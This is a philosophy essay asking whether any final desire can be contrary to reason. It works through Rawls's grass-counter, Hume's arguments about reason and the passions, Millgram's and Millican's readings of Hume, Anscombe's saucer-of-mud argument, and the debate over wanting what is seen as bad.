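# Can a rational agent want anything at all? Hume, Philippa Foot and the limits of intelligible desire

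## The question and the distinctions it needs

Philosophers disagree about whether a person's deepest aims can be contrary to reason. Everybody accepts that people can be wrong about means. A patient who takes a useless powder to get well has made a mistake that a chemist can demonstrate. It is much less clear that anyone makes that sort of mistake in wanting something for its own sake. David Hume, the Scottish philosopher whose *Treatise of Human Nature* began to appear in 1739, held that reason does not choose our ultimate ends, so no desire is contrary to reason merely because of its object. The philosopher Philippa Foot (1920–2010) tied moral judgement and practical rationality to what benefits and damages human beings, though her account of the connection changed over time.

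A convenient test case comes from *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, in which John Rawls (1999) imagines a man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass. He counts them in areas of various geometrical shapes, such as park squares and well-trimmed lawns. He is otherwise intelligent and supports himself by solving difficult mathematical problems for a fee.

What, if anything, is wrong with him? He hurts nobody and pays his way, yet the counting looks like a waste of a life. Bruckner (2016), in *Quirky Desires and Well-Being*, calls the man's desire the classic example of a quirky desire and says the trouble is that we find it hard to see what he sees in counting. Other complaints sound similar but need different arguments.

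### Three questions about the grass-counter

A want is intelligible if others can understand it as a want, because something can be said about what the person sees in its object. Bruckner gives the example of a woman who likes to watch the sunset from her deck. If she says that the colours are gorgeous, we understand the appeal. If she can only say that her parents brought her up to do it, she has explained where the habit came from but not what she sees in it. Rawls makes his own case easier than it might be, since his man enjoys counting, and "I enjoy it" at least begins to answer the question. The man would be much harder to understand if counting bored him and did not rest him, he was not after a record, and he could say nothing else about why he did it. His neighbours might then begin to doubt that he wants to count, and call it a compulsion instead.

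Whether he has any reason to count grass is a different question. We can understand a gambler who wants to win back tonight what he lost last night, and still think he has no reason to try. Similarly, a neighbour could accept that the grass-counter enjoys his lawns, and even that this enjoyment is a reason to spend an afternoon counting, but deny that he has reason to build his life around it.

If the neighbour is right, we still have to ask what sort of failure this is. The man may have reasoned badly, or he may be ill, lonely or unlucky in what he can enjoy, none of which is an error of reasoning. Rawls suggests that the man may be neurotic and may have acquired an aversion to human company early in life. That would be a sad diagnosis, but not a charge of irrationality. Cruelty raises the same difficulty, with more at stake. Nearly everyone will say that a man who enjoys tormenting others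 is wicked, but showing that he is also unreasonable takes a further argument.

### Ends, reasons and rationality

A final desire is a desire for something for its own sake, and its object is a final end. An instrumental desire is a desire for something as a means. The grass-counter wants his fees instrumentally, because they keep him alive, and he wants the counting finally. On the neurotic hypothesis, however, he counts grass to avoid dealing with people, so the counting is a means. A friend can then criticise it as a poor means, since parks have people in them and he could avoid people better behind a locked door. The dispute between Hume's followers and Foot's concerns final desires, because both sides can fault a desire that rests on a false belief about what leads to what.

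English uses the word "reason" for several things. In the sense that matters to this dispute, a reason for action is a consideration that counts in favour of doing something, whether or not it moves the agent. Philosophers often call this a "normative" reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* separates this sense from two others using the example of Shakespeare's Othello, who kills his wife Desdemona in the false belief that she has been unfaithful. The fact that he believes this explains the killing. He sees himself as acting on the infidelity itself, which never happened. No consideration justifies the murder, so he had no normative reason for it. Similarly, if a passer-by asks why a man is kneeling on the lawn with a notebook, "he wants to count the grass" is a good explanation, but it leaves open whether anything counts in favour of his doing so.

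Practical rationality is being good at recognising and acting on reasons for action. This can differ from doing what there is in fact most reason to do. Cullity and Gaut (1997), in the *Introduction* to a collection on ethics and practical reason, imagine a doctor who by mistake tells you to take a medicine that will harm you. The harm is a reason not to take it, but you have every justification for trusting the doctor, and refusing would be irrational. So someone who does what there is no good reason to do is not necessarily irrational, since he may not have been in a position to know. The grass-counter, however, knows what grass is and what counting is. If he goes wrong, it is not through ignorance of this kind, which makes him a better test than the patient.

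The two sides dispute how far practical rationality extends, but nearly all of them accept some coherence requirements, which demand that a person's desires, intentions and beliefs fit together. Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024), in *Practical Reason*, distinguish these "structural" requirements from substantive ones, which bear on what is worth doing. The most familiar structural requirement is to take the means to one's ends. A man who intends to find the total for the north lawn, knows that he must go outside to get it, and stays in bed without giving up the project is incoherent. He can fix this by getting up or by dropping the project. The grass-counter gets up and counts, so a critic cannot fault him for incoherence. Wallace and Kiesewetter add that the requirement applies to people whether or not they want to comply with it. This ought to worry a strict follower of Hume, because anyone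 who accepts the requirement has accepted a standard that does not come from desire, and must explain why there are no others.

The last distinction concerns the kinds of limit a philosopher might place on wanting. We learn some limits by watching people. Rawls himself proposes one, the Aristotelian Principle, which says that, other things equal, human beings enjoy exercising their abilities, and enjoy it more as the ability grows or the activity becomes more complex. For example, someone who can play both chess and checkers generally prefers chess. Rawls describes the principle as a psychological law and a tendency, open to exceptions. The grass-counter is an exception because he can do difficult mathematics but prefers to count blades of grass. His preference surprises us because it departs from what we have observed in other people.

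Other limits hold a priori, meaning that we can know them from a concept alone, without observing anyone. For example, nobody can know a falsehood, because a person who turns out to be wrong did not know. If the concept of wanting or of reason sets such a limit, then the grass-counter who takes no pleasure in counting may be impossible to describe coherently, or may be irrational by definition, and we could not find a counterexample by studying people.

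A priori limits can also apply to things other than wanting. Suppose the grass-counter announces that everybody has a duty to count grass. This might be a strange moral view, or not a moral view at all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018), the early Foot thought it logically impossible even to regard a practice as morally good if it had no connection to human good or harm. A claim like this does not directly limit what a person can want or has reason to want. Someone could accept that "count grass" could never be a moral principle and still think the man free to count grass.

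### Three theses that share Hume's name

Philosophers attach the word "Humean" to at least three theses. According to the Humean theory of motivation, belief alone never moves anyone to act; a desire must also be present. On the desire-based theory of reasons, an agent has a reason to act only if the act serves something the agent wants, or would want after sound deliberation. The third thesis, which deserves to be called simply the Humean view, is that no final desire is irrational merely because of its object.

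A person can hold the Humean theory of motivation and reject the Humean view, though the two are easily confused. Suppose the grass-counter has a sister who thinks that knowing about an uncounted lawn across town would never get him onto the bus unless he also wanted to count it. She thinks the same about everyone, that information alone never moves a person to act. She also thinks that wanting to count grass for its own sake is irrational, because there is nothing in it worth wanting. Her beliefs are consistent, because the first is about what it takes to move a person to act, whereas the second is about whether this desire should move him.

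The step from motivation to reasons is more tempting, and Cullity and Gaut set out the argument that usually persuades people to take it. A consideration is a reason for me only if being aware of it could motivate me when I deliberate rationally and know the facts. Motivation requires desire, and the desires I would have after such deliberation depend on the ones I have now. Therefore my reasons depend on my present desires.

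The American philosopher Thomas Nagel, whose reply Cullity and Gaut report, accepts that a desire is present whenever someone acts but denies that it has to be there beforehand. Often I want to do something because I have noticed a reason to do it. I see that you are in pain and that I could stop it, and I come to want to stop it. The desire is part of my being motivated, and noticing your pain explains why I have it. If that can happen, a reason may produce the desire that the theory of motivation requires, which leaves unsupported the argument's claim that my later desires depend on my earlier ones. Nagel's reply removes an objection to reasons of this kind but does not prove that they exist. A defender of the desire-based theory can answer that people who come to want to relieve pain already cared about others.

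Cullity and Gaut think the defender most often relies here on the Humean view itself, arguing that if ultimate desires are beyond rational criticism, deliberation has to start from whichever ones a person happens to have. They also doubt that Hume held the desire-based theory, because on their reading he recognised no normative reasons for action, whether they depend on desires or not. If they are right, Hume held the Humean view but would have rejected the desire-based theory, which is now also called Humean.

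Views attributed to Foot need dates for a similar reason, since she changed her mind twice. In 1958–59 she argued that everyone has reason to be just, and in 1972 that only people with certain desires do. In her work of 1995–2004 she argued that practical rationality itself depends on facts about human good.

### What Rawls concludes

Rawls does not think that the grass-counter is making a mistake. His verdict follows from his "purely formal" definition of a person's good as whatever the rational plan of life for that person makes it. A plan is rational if it meets the principles of rational choice and the person would choose it with full awareness of the relevant facts and after careful thought about the consequences. The principles are to take effective means to one's ends, to prefer a plan that achieves everything another plan does and more, and to prefer the plan more likely to succeed.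 None of these principles specifies an end. A person's aims count as rational if the rational plan provides for them.

Rawls stipulates that this man by nature enjoys counting grass and nothing else, and that there is no feasible way to change this. A more inclusive plan would give him no further enjoyment, so the preference for such plans does not count against his narrow life. The rational plan for him therefore centres on grass, and Rawls accepts that counting it is good for him. Rawls uses the case only to show that his definition would survive even if the Aristotelian Principle were false.

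Rawls's verdict depends largely on that stipulation. If a year of piano lessons would give the man a second pleasure, careful thought about the consequences might lead him to choose a different plan, and Rawls's definition would then lead to a different verdict. The verdict also applies only to a man who enjoys counting grass, not to someone who counts it without pleasure and can offer nothing in its favour.

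Other philosophers draw the opposite conclusion from similar cases. Bruckner cites two of them. Richard Kraut imagines a man who wants to knock down as many icicles as he can before they melt, and Kraut cannot see why this is worth the man's while. David Brink's example is a devoted collector of lint. Both use their examples against the theory that getting what one wants makes a life go well. Bruckner defends a version of that theory on which the counting can be good for the grass-counter, provided he could tell others what he finds in it. All of these philosophers are arguing about what is good for a person, and a critic could concede that the counting does the man good while still asking whether he has reason to give his life to it. Rawls starts from a definition and accepts the grass-counter as a consequence, while Kraut and Brink start from people very like him and reject a theory that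 places no limits on what a person may want. The description of the man doesn't settle which starting point is right.

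## Hume on reason and final ends, 1739–1751

Hume's famous argument about reason and desire comes from the *Treatise of Human Nature*, whose first two books came out in 1739, when he was twenty-seven. A third book, on morals, followed in 1740, and in 1751 he reworked its material as *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals*. In *Hume*, a chapter on Hume's ethics, Millican reports that Hume thought the *Enquiry* the best of all his writings, and that in 1775 he asked his printer to add a notice renouncing the *Treatise*.

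### Why reason alone moves nobody

Moralists before Hume often described virtue as the victory of reason over passion. Hume disputes this in "Of the influencing motives of the will", a section of Book 2 of *A Treatise of Human Nature*. He sets out to prove that reason alone never moves anyone to act, and that it never opposes a passion in directing the will. By "passion" he means any desire, aversion or emotion, including mild ones.

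Hume begins by dividing reasoning into two kinds. Demonstration traces relations between ideas, as when we prove a theorem. Probable reasoning traces relations between things in the world, above all cause and effect, which we know only from experience. Demonstration by itself does not move anyone to act. A merchant totals his account with someone only because he wants to know what sum will pay the debt, which is a question about cause and effect.

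Probable reasoning does affect action. When we expect pleasure or pain from something, we feel desire or aversion towards it, and the feeling spreads to whatever we believe will bring it about. We discover these connections by reasoning, so our actions change when our beliefs about them change. But the desire or aversion itself comes from the expected pleasure or pain, and reasoning only directs it. Suppose I learn for certain that the 9.15 train stops at Dundee. I will go to the station if I want to see my sister there, but not if I care about nothing and nobody in Dundee.

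The second thesis follows from the first. Only an opposing impulse can hold back a passion, and anything that can produce that impulse could also move us by itself. Reason cannot move us by itself, so it cannot hold back a passion either. Hume concludes that "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

Most people have nonetheless felt something like a struggle between reason and passion. A man who wants another drink and thinks of the drive home may feel that his reason is restraining him. Hume replies that some passions are calm. Love of life, kindness to children and a general appetite for good cause so little disturbance that we know them mainly by their effects. Reasoning is calm too, so we mistake these passions for it. The drinker's wish to get home alive and his belief about what alcohol does to drivers together restrain him. We call it strength of mind when calm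 passions regularly prevail over violent ones.

Nagel's reply about noticing someone's pain also applies to this argument, and Hume's division of reasoning into two kinds does not answer it. Hume and Nagel can agree that the person who notices the pain ends up with a desire, but disagree about where the desire came from.

### Why a passion cannot be false

Hume's second argument makes no assumption about what moves people. An idea contradicts the truth only if it misrepresents something, as a false belief misrepresents the world. A passion, he says, is an "original existence", a fact about the person and not a copy of any other fact. His anger, he writes, no more refers to some other object than his being thirsty, or sick, or more than five feet tall does. Since passions represent nothing, they cannot contradict the truth.

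Hume surely overstates his case when he says that passions do not represent anything. If I am angry with my brother for selling the car, my anger is about him and what he did, whereas my height is not about anything. Desires are also for something, and Hume describes his own examples that way. But he does not need the stronger claim to show that desires are neither true nor false. Even if a desire for rain represents rain, the desire is not mistaken if the day stays dry, whereas the belief that it is raining would be. This does not show that desires are beyond rational criticism, since we also criticise plans and questions without calling them false.

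Hume allows that a passion can be called unreasonable in two loose senses. The passion may rest on a belief in something that does not exist, as when a woman fears a burglar who turns out to be the cat. Or the person may choose means that will not achieve the end. In his own example, he wants a piece of fruit because he expects it to taste excellent, and stops wanting it when someone convinces him that it will not. He returns to the fruit in *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, the opening section of the third book. He might be wrong about its taste or about how to reach it, but he insists that no third error is possible. Even in these two cases, he says, the judgement is unreasonable and not, strictly speaking, the passion. He also thinks the errors are innocent, so we should pity someone who misjudges a fruit rather than blame him.

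### The finger, the stranger and the lesser good

If those are the only errors, some startling preferences involve no error at all. Hume gives three examples. The first is preferring the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of his finger, which he says is not contrary to reason. Someone can know exactly how small a scratch is beside such a catastrophe and still have the preference. Hume can fault the judgement of a man who wants an intact finger and forgets that it will perish with everything else, because that man has chosen a poor means to his end. The example therefore requires a man who has thought of this and prefers the destruction anyway.

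The second example reverses the selfishness of the first. Hume says that choosing his own total ruin to spare a complete stranger the slightest uneasiness would not be contrary to reason either. Together, the examples show that Hume thinks reason requires neither looking after oneself nor caring about others.

In Hume's third example, he prefers what he admits is his lesser good to his greater. A man might do this by watching another episode of a series he doesn't much like when he knows he would gain more from a night's sleep. Hume says that a trivial pleasure can, in the right circumstances, arouse a stronger desire than a great one, just as a well-placed one-pound weight can lift a hundred pounds. The example is aimed at prudence, which many people regard as the clearest case of rationality. Hume doesn't think the man's choice is contrary to reason, but a desire-based theory of reasons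 might imply that he should go to bed, since he might want to after sound deliberation.

Hume can still condemn such people. In the third book of the *Treatise*, he says that actions can be "laudable or blameable" but cannot be reasonable or unreasonable. In *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, the first appendix to the *Enquiry*, he makes the same point with Nero, the Roman emperor who killed his mother, Agrippina. Nero knew who she was and what he was doing. We detest him because we have feelings against which he had hardened himself, not because we have noticed some fact that he overlooked. On this account, a man who enjoys tormenting others is likewise wicked without having made any mistake.

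### Where the questions stop

The same appendix contains Hume's best-known argument about final ends. A man who is asked why he exercises will say that he wants to keep his health. If asked why he wants health, he will say that sickness is painful. If asked why he hates pain, he cannot give a reason, because avoiding pain is an ultimate end. He might instead say that he wants health for his work, work for money, and money for pleasure. Beyond that, Hume says, "it is an absurdity to ask for a reason". The series of reasons cannot go on for ever, so we must want some things for their own sake, because they suit human feeling. Hume counts virtue among them, since people want it without reward.

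Hume is right that the chain of reasons has to stop. A circle of reasons would not help. Someone who exercises to be fit for work, works for money and spends the money on a gym has explained each activity by the next, but not why he bothers with any of them.

It doesn't follow that we can't use reason to judge where the chain of questions stops. Proofs also stop, at premises that nobody proves, and some premises are better than others. Two people could agree that it is absurd to ask a man why he hates pain, one because nobody can have reasons for his ultimate ends, and the other because anyone who knows what pain is already has the answer. Hume takes the first view, but his examples fit the second at least as well, since they end in pain and pleasure and never in something like counting blades of grass. Foot later used the same chain of questions for her own purpose.

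### What could arouse a desire

The grass-counter would not have surprised Hume in principle, because of what he had already said about causes. In *Rules by which to judge of causes and effects*, a section of the first book, Hume writes that "Any thing may produce any thing". He means that we learn what an object causes by seeing what regularly follows it, and cannot learn this by examining the object alone. Since nothing is contrary to anything else except existence to non-existence, any two things might regularly go together. He lists volition, or willing, among the things that might arise from any object we can imagine. So nobody can work out from the idea of a thing, such as a lawn or a prime number, whether people will want it or how strongly.

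In *Of benevolence and anger*, Hume applies the principle to love. He says that we never love anyone without desiring that person's happiness. But he denies that this desire is part of love itself, because love can last for a considerable time while the lover gives no thought to the other's happiness. He concludes that love and benevolence are two passions, which go together because of how nature has made the human mind. Nature could have arranged them otherwise, and he sees "no contradiction in supposing a desire of producing misery annex'd to love".

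Hume identifies a passion by how it feels and treats the desire that comes with it as a further fact. He can therefore resist the objection, which many readers will make, that a man who wished his wife nothing but misery would not love her, whatever he felt. Someone who thinks that certain thoughts or wishes are part of the emotion itself will say that love cannot come with such a wish, and that we don't need experience to tell us so. Foot later raised an objection of this sort about pride.

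What causes a desire can also differ from what the desire is for, as when the smell of cut grass makes a man want a beer. So even if anything can cause a desire, we might not be able to understand someone as wanting just anything. Hume is badly placed to draw this distinction because he denied that passions refer to objects.

Hume says in *Of liberty and necessity* that desire and aversion arise immediately from good and evil, or from pleasure and pain. By his own principles, this apparent limit on what people can want can only be a discovery about human beings, and he allows exceptions. He writes that when someone injures him, he often wants that person to suffer, "independent of all considerations of pleasure and advantage to myself". The claim also leaves open what people can take pleasure in. Rawls, for example, imagines a man who takes pleasure in counting blades of grass.

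### What people in fact want

Hume thinks experience shows that human desires are fairly uniform. In the *Conclusion*, the last section of the *Enquiry*, he says that everyone has some kindness, a "particle of the dove" mixed in with the wolf and the serpent. He argues that even if this kindness were too weak to move a finger, it would still make us prefer what is useful to mankind when everything else is equal. A man with no more kindness than that might still let the world perish to save himself a scratch. Hume thinks real people have more, and that living in society strengthens it.

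The *Treatise* explains our concern for others through sympathy. As Millican describes it, we come to share other people's feelings by responding to signs of those feelings. In the *Enquiry*, Hume gives up trying to reduce this concern to anything simpler and treats it as a plain fact about us.

Language and reflection then widen the concern. If I call a man vicious, and not just my enemy, I expect my hearers to agree, so I have to judge him from a position they can share rather than from my own situation. Hume gives the example of an opponent in battle. Someone used to society and reflection will consider that the man is serving his own country and that anyone in his place would do the same, and so will hate him less. This reasoning changes how we feel, but it works on people who already care about more than themselves.

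The open view is therefore only the claim that reason by itself excludes no final end. Human nature still makes many final ends rare and perhaps excludes some, and we learn which ones by observing people.

Hume was probably too confident about how much people agree about virtue. He says that men of sense everywhere reject celibacy, fasting and the other "monkish virtues", but a great many people have admired them. He also relies on the fact that every language has words of praise and blame, but Millican objects that people can share the words while disagreeing about what deserves them. Everybody thinks courage is a virtue and rashness a vice, but they may draw the line between the two in very different places.

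### The sensible knave

Near the end of the *Enquiry*, Hume asks whether each of us would do best for himself by being virtuous. He finds this easy to show for most virtues. Temperance keeps people healthy, and good manners make them welcome. Justice, by which he chiefly means respect for property, is a harder case. Its benefits come from the whole system of rules, and a single just act may do no good, as when an honest man returns a fortune to a miser.

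Hume's "sensible knave" generally keeps the rules of justice, since honesty is usually the best policy, but cheats when he can gain a good deal without noticeably damaging the system. Hume admits that if a man thinks this reasoning needs an answer, it will be "a little difficult" to find one that convinces him. Hume adds that someone whose heart does not rebel at the thought of cheating has lost a considerable motive to virtue.

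Hume explains why honest people do not envy the knave. They value peace of mind and being able to look back on their conduct with satisfaction. They also see that knaves who mean to cheat only a little give in to some larger temptation and lose everyone's trust for good. Even knaves who succeed are the greatest dupes, Hume says, because they have given up the enjoyment of a good character for "worthless toys and gewgaws".

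The risk of discovery is the only consideration likely to trouble a knave, and he can reduce it by taking more care. The others depend on pleasures that he may be unable to feel. Persuading him that honesty would make him happier would not be enough either. He could agree, go on cheating, and cite Hume's own claim that it is not contrary to reason to prefer what one acknowledges to be one's lesser good.

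Millican does not count this against Hume's theory. He says that some thoroughly selfish adults are beyond persuasion, and that the best hope for them may be to act as if they cared about others until they begin to. This seems a fair defence of Hume's explanation of why people are moral, but it leaves open whether the knave has any reason to be honest.

Hume does think some final desires are better to have than others. He imagines a man who has full power to shape his own character and must choose which desire to build his happiness on. Hume recommends benevolence because it is pleasant to feel whatever our luck, and because other people wish us well when we act on it, whereas they resent our success in getting rich. He is giving advice about ends, but to someone who already wants to be happy.

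### Was Hume a Humean?

Philosophers who write about practical reasoning often use "Humean" to mean instrumentalist. An instrumentalist thinks that all practical reasoning is about how to get what one already wants. Millgram (1995), in *Was Hume a Humean?*, argues that Hume held a more extreme view in the *Treatise*, that there is no practical reasoning, not even about means.

His evidence is Hume's argument. If all reasoning is either mathematical or factual, and neither kind ends in a decision or a desire, then no reasoning does. Hume makes no exception for reasoning about means. His image of reason as the slave of the passions also fits this reading, because the instrumentalist view that a person who wants an end must adopt the means or be irrational would put reason in command of the passions.

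Millgram adapts the fruit example to show what the view involves. He imagines wanting a persimmon because he expects it to be delicious, then realising that it is unripe. Most people would stop wanting it, but if he went on wanting it, Hume could find no mistake in him. He also imagines learning that there is a persimmon on top of the refrigerator and feeling no inclination to fetch it, although he wants one and has no competing desire. On Hume's view, that is not irrational either. Our desires usually follow our beliefs because that is how human beings work, and Hume would have to regard someone whose desires did not as unusual rather than irrational.

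Defenders of the instrumentalist reading point out that Hume speaks of what "reason alone" cannot do, which suggests that reason and desire together can reach practical conclusions. Millgram answers that all reasoning, with the possible exception of mathematics, needs premises, so if desires were premises, our need for them would not set practical reasoning apart. Other readers find the strict view too strange to believe that Hume meant it. Nicholas Sturgeon, whom Millgram quotes, finds it in the *Treatise* but doubts that Hume took it seriously. Christine Korsgaard reads Hume as an instrumentalist.

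Millgram thinks Hume did mean that reason is the slave of the passions, because of his theory of ideas. Hume thought of ideas as something like pictures, which represent things by resembling them. Two pictures of the same thing can differ only in brightness, or "vivacity", so a bright picture of a golden mountain is a belief that there is one and a dim picture is a mere fancy. Desire has no place on this scale, since more evidence makes a belief brighter without turning it into a desire, and a fading desire does not become a belief. Hume therefore had to treat desires as something other than pictures, with no content to reason about. If this is right, anyone who rejects the picture theory needs a different argument for the slavery of reason.

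Millican is less inclined to see a radical doctrine here. Hume cannot have meant that beliefs never move us, since he says elsewhere that beliefs about coming pleasure or pain are the main driver of our actions. Millican suggests that in the argument from truth and falsehood, Hume is only naming two kinds of mental activity, "reason" for discovering what is true and "will" for acting. He also notes that Hume left the argument out of his later works.

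The wording of the *Treatise* favours Millgram's reading. Hume says that the judgement, not the passion, is unreasonable, and he calls any other way of speaking "figurative and improper". The *Enquiry* is more open to interpretation. In its chain of questions, health seems a perfectly good reason to exercise, although Hume may mean only that it explains why the man exercises. Millgram himself thinks the passage sounds instrumentalist. He suggests that Hume may have been able to accept means-end reasoning after giving up the single scale of vivacity in an appendix to the *Treatise*.

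On either reading, Hume accepts the Humean view that no desire is irrational because of its object. On Millgram's reading this is trivially true, because no desire is irrational at all. If Millgram is right, a philosopher who holds that reason governs our means but not our ends cannot rely on Hume for support.

### How far the argument reaches

Hume's argument depends on his definition of "reason", which in the *Treatise* is the discovery of truth or falsehood. Millgram objects that nobody who believed in practical reasoning would accept this definition, since they would consider practical reasoning a third kind that Hume has left out. On that view, the man who prefers the end of the world to a scratch may be badly irrational even though he has no false beliefs, because he gives no weight to billions of deaths.

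The third book contains two replies to this. In the first, Hume asks his opponents to name the fact or relation that reason is supposed to discover. He imagines an oak whose acorn grows into a sapling that kills it. The sapling stands in the same relation to the oak as a murderer does to the father he kills. Nobody blames the sapling, though we would have to if the wrong lay in that relation.

Hume's second reply is that "'tis one thing to know virtue, and another to conform the will to it." Even if there were truths about right and wrong, they would have to move every rational mind, and we cannot prove before experience that anything will.

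This second reply is weaker, because a standard can apply to someone it does not motivate. The man who intends to count the north lawn and stays in bed without giving up the plan is incoherent, whether or not this bothers him. Anyone who accepts this cannot reject a rational standard for ends merely because some people would ignore it. Hume could avoid the objection by denying that the man in bed is irrational, as Millgram thinks he would, but most of Hume's modern followers would be unwilling to do so.

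Hume's demand to name the fact that makes an action wrong is harder to dismiss. He addressed it to philosophers who thought that we could prove moral truths as we prove theorems in geometry, and someone who says that pain or injury counts against an action is not offering a theorem. But she still has to explain why it counts even for a person who does not care about it. Hume himself criticized many ends, from fasting to the pursuit of trinkets, but he denied that such criticism could show an error of reason. To prove him wrong, she would have to say what the knave has failed to understand.

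## Anscombe on what can be wanted, and the dispute over wanting the bad, 1957 onwards

Hume thought that only experience could teach us what people want. In *Intention* (1957), a short book about what it is to do something on purpose, Elizabeth Anscombe asks the more basic question of what we must know about someone before we can understand him as wanting a thing at all. Anscombe, a British philosopher, taught at Oxford with Foot and was her close friend.

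Anscombe studies the answers people give when asked why they are doing what they are doing. She is after reasons like the one in Orsi's survey *The Guise of the Good* (2015), where a man at work gets up to put drops in his eyes because they feel tired. As with the woman who watches the sunset, a story about upbringing is not the kind of answer she wants.

Anscombe accepts that someone doodling during a phone call may say they are doing it for no particular reason. But she does not accept that answer from a man who hunts out all the green books in his house and spreads them carefully on the roof. We would suppose he was joking, because we could make no sense of his answer.

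### A saucer of mud

In a famous passage in sections 37 to 40, Anscombe suggests that anyone who thinks a person can want anything at all should try telling someone "I want a saucer of mud", or a twig of mountain ash. The listener will probably ask what for. If the speaker replies that he doesn't want it for anything, he just wants it, the listener will try to find out what is desirable about it, unless he guesses that the speaker is a philosopher or dismisses him as "a dull babbling loon". Perhaps the mud is a symbol of something, or is delightful to touch, or the speaker likes to have a thing to call his own. If the speaker rejects all these suggestions and says that he need not explain what is desirable about mud, because philosophers have shown that anything can be an object of desire, Anscombe calls his answer "fair nonsense".

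Anscombe tests the claim on a man who suddenly says that he wants a pin, but not for any purpose. We give him one. He smiles, thanks us, says that his want is gratified, puts the pin down and forgets about it. Why should we say that he wanted a pin? He might equally have wanted to see whether we would bother to fetch one. We would have better grounds if he carried the pin in his hand from then on, but then he could probably tell us why, for example that he feels uncomfortable without it.

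Anscombe calls a description of this sort a desirability characterisation. It shows what is attractive about the wanted thing, and so ends the question "what for?". Her models are the words Aristotle uses in setting out practical reasoning, such as "pleasant" and "suitable". If a man says he wants the mud because it will soothe a wasp sting, nobody needs to ask what is attractive about that. The questions stop in much the same places as Hume's did, but for Anscombe someone who has mentioned pain has already given a reason.

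Rarity does not explain why wanting mud is puzzling, since we easily understand people with very rare hobbies. A person needs some desirability characterisation of whatever he pursues, but he need not pursue everything that has one. For example, he can believe that lobster is delicious and still order the soup because lobster made him ill last time.

The pin example shows that saying "I want it" is not enough to make a want, but it does not quite prove Anscombe's point. A man might take great trouble to get mud, guard it and be upset when it dried out. The example does not show that, to want the mud, he must also be able to tell us what he sees in it. Anscombe herself writes that the primitive sign of wanting is trying to get, and dogs and babies try to get things without saying anything. She also allows for people who are bad with words. She remarks that if a man fetches odd objects and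 protects them, his wanting is already beginning to make sense, because he evidently wants to own them. That is a natural guess for us to make, but he might reject it. Warren Quinn later exploited this gap in the argument with his example of a man who turns on radios.

### How much the limit lets in

Almost anything can still be wanted, if the person sees some good in it. "Good is multiform", Anscombe says, and Orsi likewise treats "good" here as a stand-in for more specific ideas, including the beneficial, the agreeable, the beautiful, the morally right and the lesser evil. The limit is formal, in that every want must have some description of this kind, but wants need not all share the same one. Psychological hedonism, by contrast, holds that each of us ultimately wants only his own pleasure.

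Anscombe picks a horrible example so that the reader's moral approval plays no part. Some Nazis are trapped and certain to be killed, near a compound that holds Jewish children. One of the men sets up a mortar. Asked why, he says it is the best way to kill the children. Asked why he would do that, he says it befits a Nazi to spend his last hour exterminating Jews. Anscombe says this answer ends the questions. We know what he sees in the killing, though what he sees is vile. Killing the children benefits nobody, so a want can be intelligible without aiming at human good. Foot's essays of 1958–59 move from intelligible wants to human harm, a step Anscombe's argument does not take.

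In Milton's *Paradise Lost*, Satan says "Evil be thou my good". Anscombe thinks this can make sense, though some philosophers thought it could not, as long as Satan has an answer when we ask what is good about its being bad. He might say that what people call good is feeble, slavish and inglorious, and that in choosing evil he keeps his "intact liberty in the unsubmissiveness of my will". In *Wickedness* (1984), Mary Midgley reads Satan as someone who has exalted liberty above everything else. She thinks we can then ask him, as he asks himself, whether his dignity really matters more than all his happiness and that of his followers. We can ask this only once we know what he wants liberty for, or at least what he admires in it.

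Anscombe does not call strange wants irrational either. She describes a man who collects bits of bone three inches long. To understand the collection as something he was aiming at, we would need to hear what he thought was good about the bones, which a collector will usually be happy to explain. We may still think he is wasting his time. Anscombe leaves it to ethics to decide whether some goods are greater than others, and whether a man need ever prefer the greater. So nothing in these sections counts against Hume's man who prefers his lesser good. Even the man who would let the world perish to save his finger from a scratch can make his want intelligible by saying that scratches hurt.

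Rawls's grass-counter passes Anscombe's test too, because he enjoys counting. If he did not enjoy it and could say nothing else in its favour, Anscombe would object that we do not yet know what he wants, and so cannot decide whether it is sensible to want it.

One part of the limit is not purely formal. According to Anscombe, a person may see a good in a thing that the thing doesn't have, but that good "must really be one of the many forms of good". Bond (1981), in *On Desiring the Desirable*, explains the difference. A man who wants a tonic because he thinks it will cure his headaches may be wrong about the tonic, but he is right that a cure would be desirable. If he wanted it because the name on the bottle has eleven letters, we couldn't see what he was after, even though he was right about the letters.

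Anscombe gives many examples of descriptions that make a want intelligible, but no general test that would include relief from headaches and exclude having eleven letters. She could reply that no test is needed, since we all recognise such descriptions when we hear them. This works well for pleasure and health, but less well for "it befits a Nazi", which someone who had never met the idea of a duty to a movement might find as baffling as the eleven letters. Perhaps he would need to learn more about the people who talk that way. But learning more about the man with the bottle might make the eleven letters intelligible too, since he may belong to a sect for whom eleven is holy. The label would then be a symbol to him, which is one of the things Anscombe's listener thought of asking about the mud.

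### Can people want what they see as bad?

The guise of the good is the idea that whatever we want, we see as good in some respect. The name comes from a formula of the medieval schools. Orsi traces the idea from Plato and Aristotle through Aquinas, and credits Anscombe and the American philosopher Donald Davidson with reviving it in the twentieth century, though he notes that scholars disagree about whether Anscombe accepted Orsi's version. In that version, to want something is, at least in part, to see it as worth having or doing, and this is supposed to follow from what wanting is.

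The guise of the good, the thesis that we want only what we see as good, is easy to confuse with its converse, that we want whatever we see as good. The difference matters for Michael Stocker's attack in "Desiring the Bad" (1979). Stocker thought that philosophers had drawn an absurdly healthy picture of the mind. People who are depressed, exhausted or in despair often see perfectly well how much good they could do, and have no wish to do any of it. A woman in this state may agree that a visit from her sister would please them both, yet leave her sister's letter unanswered. Her case is a counterexample to the converse, because she sees a good without wanting it, but it doesn't refute the guise of the good, which rules out only wanting something without seeing any good in it.

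Stocker's cases of anger are harder for the thesis to explain. He says that people who are furious, jealous or humiliated often want precisely to do harm, and not always to the person who hurt them. Suppose a man who has just lost his job comes home and smashes the model ship his son has spent the winter building. We might say that the man wanted relief, which is a good. Stocker would answer that he wanted to destroy the ship, because smashing a pile of old plates would have been enough if his aim had been relief. The man also doesn't think his son deserved it.

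David Velleman criticized Anscombe's portrayal of Satan in "The Guise of the Good" (1992). Her Satan rejects what everyone else calls good only because he has found something he thinks better. Velleman calls him "a rather sappy Satan" because he still loves the good. A more thorough Satan, Velleman argues, would want evil because it is evil, and would not console himself with the thought of his liberty.

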